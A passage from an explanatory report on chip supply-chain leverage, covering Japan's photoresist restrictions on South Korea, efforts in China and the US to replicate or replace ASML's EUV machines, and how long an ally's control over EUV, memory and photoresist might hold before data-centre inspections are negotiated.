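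The South Korean government and its chipmakers responded by paying for alternatives. DuPont, an American company, announced that it would make EUV photoresist in South Korea. Samsung later began using a resist from the Korean firm Dongjin Semichem in production. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, but some of the business did not return. The episode reduced the power of Japanese companies, though they still lead the market.

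EUV machines are much harder to copy. Barnett notes that new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even if the project met either date, Chinese factories would not immediately get dozens of reliable machines a year, as ASML's customers do.

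American efforts to replace ASML's technology would matter more in an embargo on the United States. With federal support, the start-up xLight is developing a more powerful EUV light source, but it intends the source to work with ASML's machines, so it would not remove the need for them. Another start-up, Substrate, wants to replace those machines by printing chips with X-rays, but has not yet shown that it can do so in volume production. A Dutch embargo would probably bring both companies much more money.

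An ally could therefore expect its control over EUV to outlast several years of restriction, but its control over memory or photoresist might weaken within two or three years. It would have to negotiate any inspections of American and Chinese data centres before its control weakened.
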